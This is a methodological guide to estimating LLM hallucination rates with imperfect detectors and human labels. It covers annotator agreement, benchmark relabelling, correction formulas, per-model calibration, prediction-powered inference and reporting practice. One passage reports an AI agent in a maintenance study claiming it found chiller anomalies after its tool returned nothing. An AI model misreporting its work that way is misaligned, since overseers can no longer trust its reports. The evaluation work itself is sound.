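| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |

The judge was almost evenly split on the summaries that people also found hard to classify. Improving the detector could not give those summaries a clear right answer.

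FaithJudge needs human labels for other summaries of each article, so it suits a leaderboard that tests new models on the same articles. Different models often make the same mistake about an article, so the judge can reuse the annotators' label for it, but it will also repeat the annotators' errors.

### How much agreement to expect

Human agreement depends heavily on the task. The table includes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that also works for more than two annotators.

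| Material | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic answers, HalluScore | Two people | Kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| Arabic answers, HalluTruthQA | People | Kappa 0.92 for hallucinated or not, 0.80 for detailed error types |
| English answers, Valjakka and colleagues | Two people | Kappa 0.81 |
| FaithBench, consistent or unwanted only | Two or three people, after discussion | Alpha 0.75 |
| FaithBench, with questionable as a third class | Two or three people, after discussion | Alpha 0.58 |
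| Records of AI agents at work | One person and a judge model | Kappa 0.46 |

The first two rows come from the datasets used in Halluscoring 2026, a competition Alansari and colleagues ran. Annotators could compare outputs against verified answers, and the HalluScore guidelines explicitly covered awkward cases. For example, annotators were to count a wrong answer given with clear hesitation as an error but not a hallucination.

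A task can be hard for detectors even when human agreement is high. The winning systems in the competition's detection task had an AUROC of only 0.77. The rules limited systems to 13 billion parameters and banned searching, and both winners used only the question and the answer. Since the annotators agreed so closely, most disagreements between them and the detectors are probably detector errors.

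The last row comes from *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), which studied 225 records of AI agents doing simulated industrial maintenance. In one record, an anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the next agent reported that it had found anomalies in a chiller.

The judge model and the human annotators agreed least on errors that can only be found by comparing several steps. Kappa was 0.21 for logical errors, where a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and 0.18 for referential errors, where an agent refers to something absent from the earlier steps. It was about 0.6 or higher for the other three types. The judge model found only 4 of the 21 logical errors that the annotators marked and 3 of the 17 referential ones. Raw agreement was still about 90% for both types, because these errors were rare and both agreed on most of the records without them.

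Badave and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that qualified reviewers could legitimately disagree about these errors. But they compared each human reviewer with a judge model, not with another person, so the low kappas could equally reflect a judge that misses subtle errors. The reviewers also received the judge's verdict in the same file and were told to ignore it at first. If any of them looked at it early, the true agreement could be even lower.

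### Do models label better than people?

Researchers have argued since at least 2024 that models can outperform annotators. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, their search-based checker, with crowd annotators on about 16,000 claims from the biographies in Min and colleagues' study. The two agreed on 72% of the claims. Wei's team then checked 100 of the disputed claims themselves and found SAFE right on 76 and the annotators on 19.

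The comparison was not quite even, because the annotators had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the web. If an annotator correctly marked a claim as unsupported by Wikipedia but another website confirmed it, the researchers would count the annotator as wrong.

Reviewers have also changed many of RAGTruth's labels. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently rechecked 408 responses, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues rechecked 2,675 responses using a language model. The model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed each of those. The number of responses labeled as hallucinated rose to 1.68 times the original figure.

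Some of the additions are obvious corrections. In one case, the source reported that 95 passengers and 5 crew were ill, 100 people in total, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other additions are debatable. One source called Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the response called it "a common route". The new labels mark this as unsupported, though some annotators would accept it as a paraphrase. Unsupported generalizations like this one are the largest group of new spans, at 39%, so the relabelling probably made the standard stricter as well as correcting mistakes.

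LettuceDetect, which was trained on the original kind of label, had 91% precision but only 55% recall on the new labels. Annotators may also mark too much. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the spans that GPT-5-mini missed in their benchmark, SHAM-Bench, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling error.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, for hallucinations and gave a reason for each verdict. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval.

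These studies show that models can find many annotation errors. Whether they label better than people overall is harder to establish, for several reasons.

#### Reviewing only the disputes

Suppose that annotators and a model each label 1,000 claims and each get 100 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong in the same way. They disagree on 120 claims, and each is right on 60 of them. Even if reviewers settle all 120 correctly, the 40 shared errors stay in the data, and the model seems to be 94% accurate when it is really 90%. The annotators' accuracy is overstated by the same amount, so the comparison between the two is still fair.

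Comparing detectors with annotators is unfair if the reviewers see only some of the disputes. Seo and colleagues had about 700 disputed examples and inspected the 344 with the most convincing explanations. Among those, mislabelled examples outnumbered model errors by 117 to 68. But 117 is only about a sixth of all the disputed examples, and the ones they didn't inspect may have included many more model errors. They designed the procedure to find bad labels, so the tally doesn't show whether annotators or models were wrong more often across all the disputes.

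Checking some undisputed cases helps reveal shared errors. Yu and colleagues checked 70 such cases and found over 98% correct, so at most one was wrong. This result is reassuring, but one error in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8%, which would mean more than 80 errors among the 1,129 responses they left alone.

#### Persuasive explanations

Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers saw the models' reasons and the words each model had marked as hallucinated. The table shows how often the reviewers accepted a verdict that conflicted with the original label, whether one model or both gave it.

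| Model verdict | QAGS-C | SummEval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, against a "consistent" label | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 | 92% |
| Consistent, against a "hallucinated" label | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 | 44% |

The models may have found real errors that the annotators had missed. Seeing a quoted phrase and a reason may also have made reviewers more likely to accept a hallucination verdict. Or the reviewers may have been strict, since they also tended to keep a "hallucinated" label when a model disputed it. Telling these explanations apart would require other reviewers to judge the same summaries without seeing the models' reasons.

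The original SummEval labels also followed a strict rule, under which a summary counted as hallucinated if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency. Some of the labels that the reviewers overturned may therefore come from this rule rather than from a careless annotator.

When the two reviewers couldn't agree, a majority of five votes decided the case, and two of those votes came from the models being scored. The models' votes could therefore have affected their own scores, but in at most 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases.

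#### Shared errors

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, because models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, both models' answers differed from the label in 84 cases, and the reviewers upheld the label in 14. All 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues found had passed three rounds of automatic review. GPT-4o-mini did all three rounds, so the same weaknesses could have affected each one.

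For now, the evidence supports using models to choose which labels people should recheck. It doesn't support replacing the labels with the models' verdicts.

### Telling slips, ambiguity and detector errors apart

Before rechecking anything, an evaluator should confirm that the detector and the annotators used the same reference and the same rule for deciding whether a claim is supported. If they didn't, rerunning the detector with the annotators' rule may remove most of the disagreements, as it did for GPT-5.4.

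New annotators can then label the disputed claims without seeing either verdict. They should quote the evidence for each decision and be able to call a claim debatable. The evaluator should mix in some undisputed claims to catch errors that the detector and the first annotators share, and to keep the new annotators from assuming that every claim is a problem case. Comparing verdicts on whole claims works best, because people who agree about an error often mark different words.

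| Cause | Example from the bridge answer | What new annotators do | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator slip | The original annotator missed the 2021 reopening and rejected "two years later" | Accept the claim and quote the same sentence | Correct the label |
| Ambiguity | The rule doesn't mention rounding, and the answer gives 410 metres as "about 400" | Disagree, or call it debatable | Add a rule and relabel, or score it separately |
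| Detector error | The detector accepted "after a collision" | Reject the claim because the source gives no cause | Keep the label and count the error |

If the new annotators disagree, the evaluator can show each of them the opposing argument. An annotator who changes their verdict because the argument points to a sentence they overlooked has corrected a mistake. If they change it without new evidence, the claim is probably ambiguous, or the argument was merely persuasive.

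Three new annotators are enough for most claims, but they will sometimes agree by chance. If a claim is so ambiguous that each annotator is equally likely to accept or reject it, all three will agree 25% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to about 6%. At four minutes per claim, three people need 20 hours in total to label 100 claims, and five need about 33. It therefore makes sense to use five annotators only for claims that could change the result.

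## Estimating a hallucination rate with an imperfect detector

The share of claims a detector flags usually differs from the share that are unsupported. In the example that introduced precision and recall, the detector flagged 25 of 100 claims, although only 20 were unsupported. It missed 5 of those 20 and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 80. An evaluator with human labels for a sample of claims can measure both kinds of mistake and correct the rate for them. The corrections below treat the human labels as right, so errors in the labels carry over into the result.

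### The correction formula

Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags (another name for recall). The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of supported claims that it flags. The flagged rate, *r*, is then

*r* = *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*

and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, *s* is 15/20, or 75%, and *f* is 10/80, or 12.5%. The corrected rate is (25 − 12.5)/(75 − 12.5), or 20%, which matches the true rate.

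Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The formula requires *s* to be larger than *f*. If the two are equal, the detector flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its flags contain no information about the rate.

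The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate *u* is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *u* is above it. For a detector with a sensitivity (*s*) of 80% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 5%, this threshold is 20%, so models with a true rate below 20% look worse than they are and models above it look better.

### Calibrating each model separately

Sensitivity depends on the type of error as well as the detector. Suppose 10% of the claims from each of two models are unsupported, but Model A tends to get dates wrong while Model B subtly changes the meaning of its source. The detector catches 80% of A's errors and 50% of B's, and its false-positive rate is 5% for both.

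| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged rate | 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% | 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own sensitivity | 7.5/75 = 10% | 4.5/45 = 10% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 65% | 7.5/60 = 12.5% | 4.5/60 = 7.5% |

The flagged rates make B look 3 points better. Correcting them with a sensitivity measured separately for each model removes this false difference, but using one average sensitivity for both widens it to 5 points.

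Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49 points).

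Separate calibration removed most of the bias but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval was this wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. *s* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so a small value magnifies sampling error. In such a case, improving the judge would help more than improving the formula.

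Lee and colleagues point out that a calibration stays valid when the true rate changes, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. That could justify reusing it on a new batch of responses from the same model. Fiedler's results are a good reason to check it before reusing it on a different model.

### False positives in long responses

A detector with a low false-positive rate per claim can still wrongly flag most fully supported responses. If a response has 20 claims, all supported, and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent errors. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per claim.

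A flag on a response is also weak evidence that the response contains an error. If one of the 20 claims is unsupported and the detector's sensitivity is 80%, the detector flags the response 92% of the time, compared with 64% for a clean response. So *s* − *f* falls from 0.75 for claims to 0.28 for responses. An evaluator who needs a response-level rate should measure *s* and *f* on whole responses instead of reusing the claim-level figures. Flagging a response only when at least two or three of its claims are flagged may also work better, though it will miss more isolated errors.

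### *Verify with Caution*

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured how far detectors misjudge the error rates of real systems. They ran five detectors (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck) on LLM-AggreFact, whose claims people had already labelled. They split its 11 datasets into 14, of which 12 contain text from several systems. For each system, they compared the share of claims the detector flagged with the share annotators had marked as unsupported.

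The table gives the rates for one system that summarized interviews (TofuEval) and two GPT-4 systems that answered experts' questions (ExpertQA).

| System and unit | Annotators | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck (7B) | MiniCheck (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, claims | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
| TofuEval, whole summaries | 49.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 78.8% |
| ExpertQA, system 1, claims | 20.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% | 46.9% |
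| ExpertQA, system 2, claims | 22.1% | 52.8% | 74.8% | 86.3% |

On the interview data, GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%. But GPT-4 Turbo flags 41% of unsupported claims and 4% of supported ones, while MiniCheck flags 63% and 25%. As a result, GPT-4 Turbo underestimates the error rate and MiniCheck overestimates it, and the gap between their estimates is much wider for whole summaries.

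The two ExpertQA systems are a real version of Models A and B. Annotators found nearly equal error rates, but the 7B MiniCheck flagged four times as many claims from one as from the other. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that wrong human labels may explain some of these gaps.

Godbole and Jia also checked, on eight datasets, whether each detector found the same significant differences between pairs of systems as human labels did. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs, and the 7B MiniCheck was wrong about 20%. In these cases, the detectors either found a significant difference that the human labels did not show or missed one that they did, but neither detector reversed a significant difference.

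#### When the correction backfires

Godbole and Jia then tried to correct the 7B MiniCheck's rates on RAGTruth. They calibrated on one system's claims and applied the result to the other five, repeating this with each of the six systems as the calibration set. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Type of text | No correction | Correction formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
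| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Question answering | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Database records | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made three of the four results worse. It applied one system's calibration to the others, and that calibration sometimes relied on very few errors. For the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the average error was 66 points when the formula was calibrated on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had 0.8% of its claims unsupported. It was 1.8 points, about half the uncorrected error, when the formula was calibrated on Llama-2-13B, which had 9.6% unsupported. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate.

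Adjusting the threshold worked better. They chose the threshold at which the flagged rate on the calibration system equalled the human rate, so that false flags and misses cancelled out. Choosing it for the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four types of text. But false flags and misses cancel exactly only at the calibration system's error rate. If another model's true rate is 10 points higher, its flagged rate is only 10 × (*s* − *f*) points higher, so this method understates real differences between models.

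### Why overall agreement is not enough

A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a detector more often misses hallucinations or flags correct text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to label answers as right or wrong, and validated it on TruthfulQA, where human labels were available. The answers were short, and each was labeled as a whole rather than claim by claim.

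| | People: wrong | People: right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: wrong | 869 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini: right | 4 | 897 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with people on 95.3% of the 1,853 answers, but 83 of its 87 mistakes were rejections of right answers, typically ones that were hedged or incomplete. It rejected 8.5% of the right answers and accepted 0.5% of the wrong ones. A judge that erred mostly by accepting wrong answers could agree with people just as often and make models look better than they are.

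The imbalance had little effect on the estimate in this sample because nearly half the answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini flagged 51% of answers as wrong, and the true share was 47%. For a model with only 5% wrong answers, the same error rates would give an estimate of 0.05 × 0.995 + 0.95 × 0.085, or about 13%, and most of the flagged answers would actually be correct.

The 8.5% may also understate how often a judge wrongly rejects right answers when it checks each answer only once. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers, had GPT-5 mini recheck the ones it had rejected, and discarded 147 that it then accepted. If people had labelled all 147 as right, the first pass would have wrongly rejected 230 of 1,127 right answers, or 20%. An evaluator should validate the same procedure that produces the published rate, including any rechecking and discarding.

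### Drawing the human-labelled sample

The simplest sound design is to take a separate random sample of each model's responses, drawn from those the evaluator wants to describe, and have people label the claims. For *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, two annotators labelled the 511 claims in 100 randomly drawn responses before any filtering.

A random sample may contain too few errors to estimate a detector's sensitivity precisely. Among 200 claims from Model A, about 20 would be unsupported, and if the detector flagged 16 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 58% to 92%. Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged claims saves effort but can overstate sensitivity. With 100 of each from Model A, people would find about 64 unsupported claims in the flagged group and 2 in the unflagged group, so sensitivity would appear to be 64/66, or 97%, instead of 80%.

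This design still works if the evaluator weights each group's hallucination rate by the group's share of all claims. Model A's detector flags 12.5% of claims, so the estimate is 0.125 × 64% + 0.875 × 2%, or 9.8%. But the result depends heavily on those two missed errors, so it makes sense to label more of the unflagged claims.

The measured rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Valjakka and colleagues drew their 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from three datasets. The models hallucinated in 72% of answers from one dataset and about 30% from each of the others, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate. Valjakka and colleagues therefore treat their sample as a test of labelling methods, not as an estimate of how common hallucination is. An evaluator who wants a rate for ordinary use has to sample prompts from ordinary use or weight the results to match it.

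### Confidence intervals

Because errors cluster within responses, 20 claims from one response are less informative than 20 claims from different responses. The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group.

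Suppose people label 2,000 claims, 20 from each of 100 responses, and find 10% unsupported. Treating the claims as independent gives a 95% interval of ±1.3 points. If ρ, the correlation between claims in the same response, is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, the sample is equivalent to about 690 independent claims, and the interval is ±2.2 points. Labelling five claims from each of 400 responses would lower the design effect to 1.4, but the annotators would have to read four times as many sources.

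An evaluator can use the bootstrap instead of estimating ρ. A program draws responses at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeps every claim from each one, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) describes this method for items that come from the same original example.

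The size of the effect varies. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a library for comparing models, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times the usual ones after accounting for grouping. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, resampling sections instead of whole responses narrowed the intervals for recall, but moved their limits by at most 3 percentage points.

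The uncertainty in a corrected rate comes from both the responses that the detector checked and the smaller sample that people labelled, so Fiedler resamples both. When two models have answered the same prompts, the program should resample the prompts and keep both models' responses to each, because some prompts are hard for both models.

### Combining human and automatic labels

If the human-labelled claims are a random sample, they already give an unbiased estimate of the rate. The detector is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise, and with the correction formula it often doesn't. Lee and colleagues derive when the formula helps, assuming unlimited automatic labels. If a detector correctly classifies 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, the formula helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, and many hallucination rates are below 17%. They also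 tested seven automatic judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). The evaluator takes the flagged rate for all the claims and subtracts how much the detector overstated the rate in the labelled sample. Suppose the detector flags 12.5% of 10,000 claims from Model A. People label another 500 random claims and find 10.4% unsupported, while the detector flags 13.0% of the same 500. The estimate is 12.5 − (13.0 − 10.4), or 9.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimator is unbiased for samples of any size. The method also doesn't require separate estimates of *s* and *f*.

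A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the detector counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in all claims − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the detector. The best λ for Model A is about 0.6, which gives 10.4 + 0.6 × (12.5 − 13.0), or 10.1%. For a poor detector the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels instead of becoming unstable.

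The next table compares the methods for Models A and B, using 10,000 automatic labels and 500 human labels for each model. The margins of error are for 95% intervals and come from the variance formulas, with claims treated as independent.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | ±0.6 points, but 2.5 too high | ±0.6 points, but 0.5 too low |
| Human labels only | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
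| Correction formula | ±3.0 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±2.0 | ±2.3 |

For Model A, PPI++ makes 500 human labels about as informative as 890 would be alone. For Model B, with the weaker detector, it makes them about as informative as 630. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the 10,000 automatic labels might suggest.

The labelled claims have to represent the rest. If they come from an older version of the model, or from prompts that produce more errors, prediction-powered inference is biased. The standard version also assumes that the evaluator doesn't choose which claims to label based on earlier labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, so it doesn't fully correct a comparison made with a very poor judge.

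### What to report

Belikova and Rykov argue that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks have similar enough definitions of hallucination, units of evaluation, methods for turning outputs into labels, metrics and data. A reader can check this only if the evaluator states these details. The table shows what a report on Model A might contain.

| Item | Example |
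|---|---|
| Evidence | The source documents supplied with each prompt, saved on a stated date |
| Labelling rule | Undetermined claims count as unsupported; rounding within 5% is allowed |
| Splitter | Model version and prompt; 20 claims per response on average; 3% of sentences discarded as ambiguous |
| Detector | Model version, prompt and reasoning setting |
| Threshold | 0.5, chosen on separate labelled claims |
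| Averaging | All claims pooled; refusals left out and reported separately |
| Human check | Five random claims from each of 100 responses; two annotators and their kappa; sensitivity and false-positive rate with intervals |
| Result | 12.5% flagged; 10.1% after PPI++, with a 95% interval of 7.8% to 12.4%, resampled by response |

For comparisons between models, Fiedler also recommends stating whether the models shared a calibration and how much *s* − *f* differed between them. If it differed a lot, or was low for either model, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. The report should also include the uncorrected flagged rate, so that readers who later get better estimates of *s* and *f* can redo the correction.
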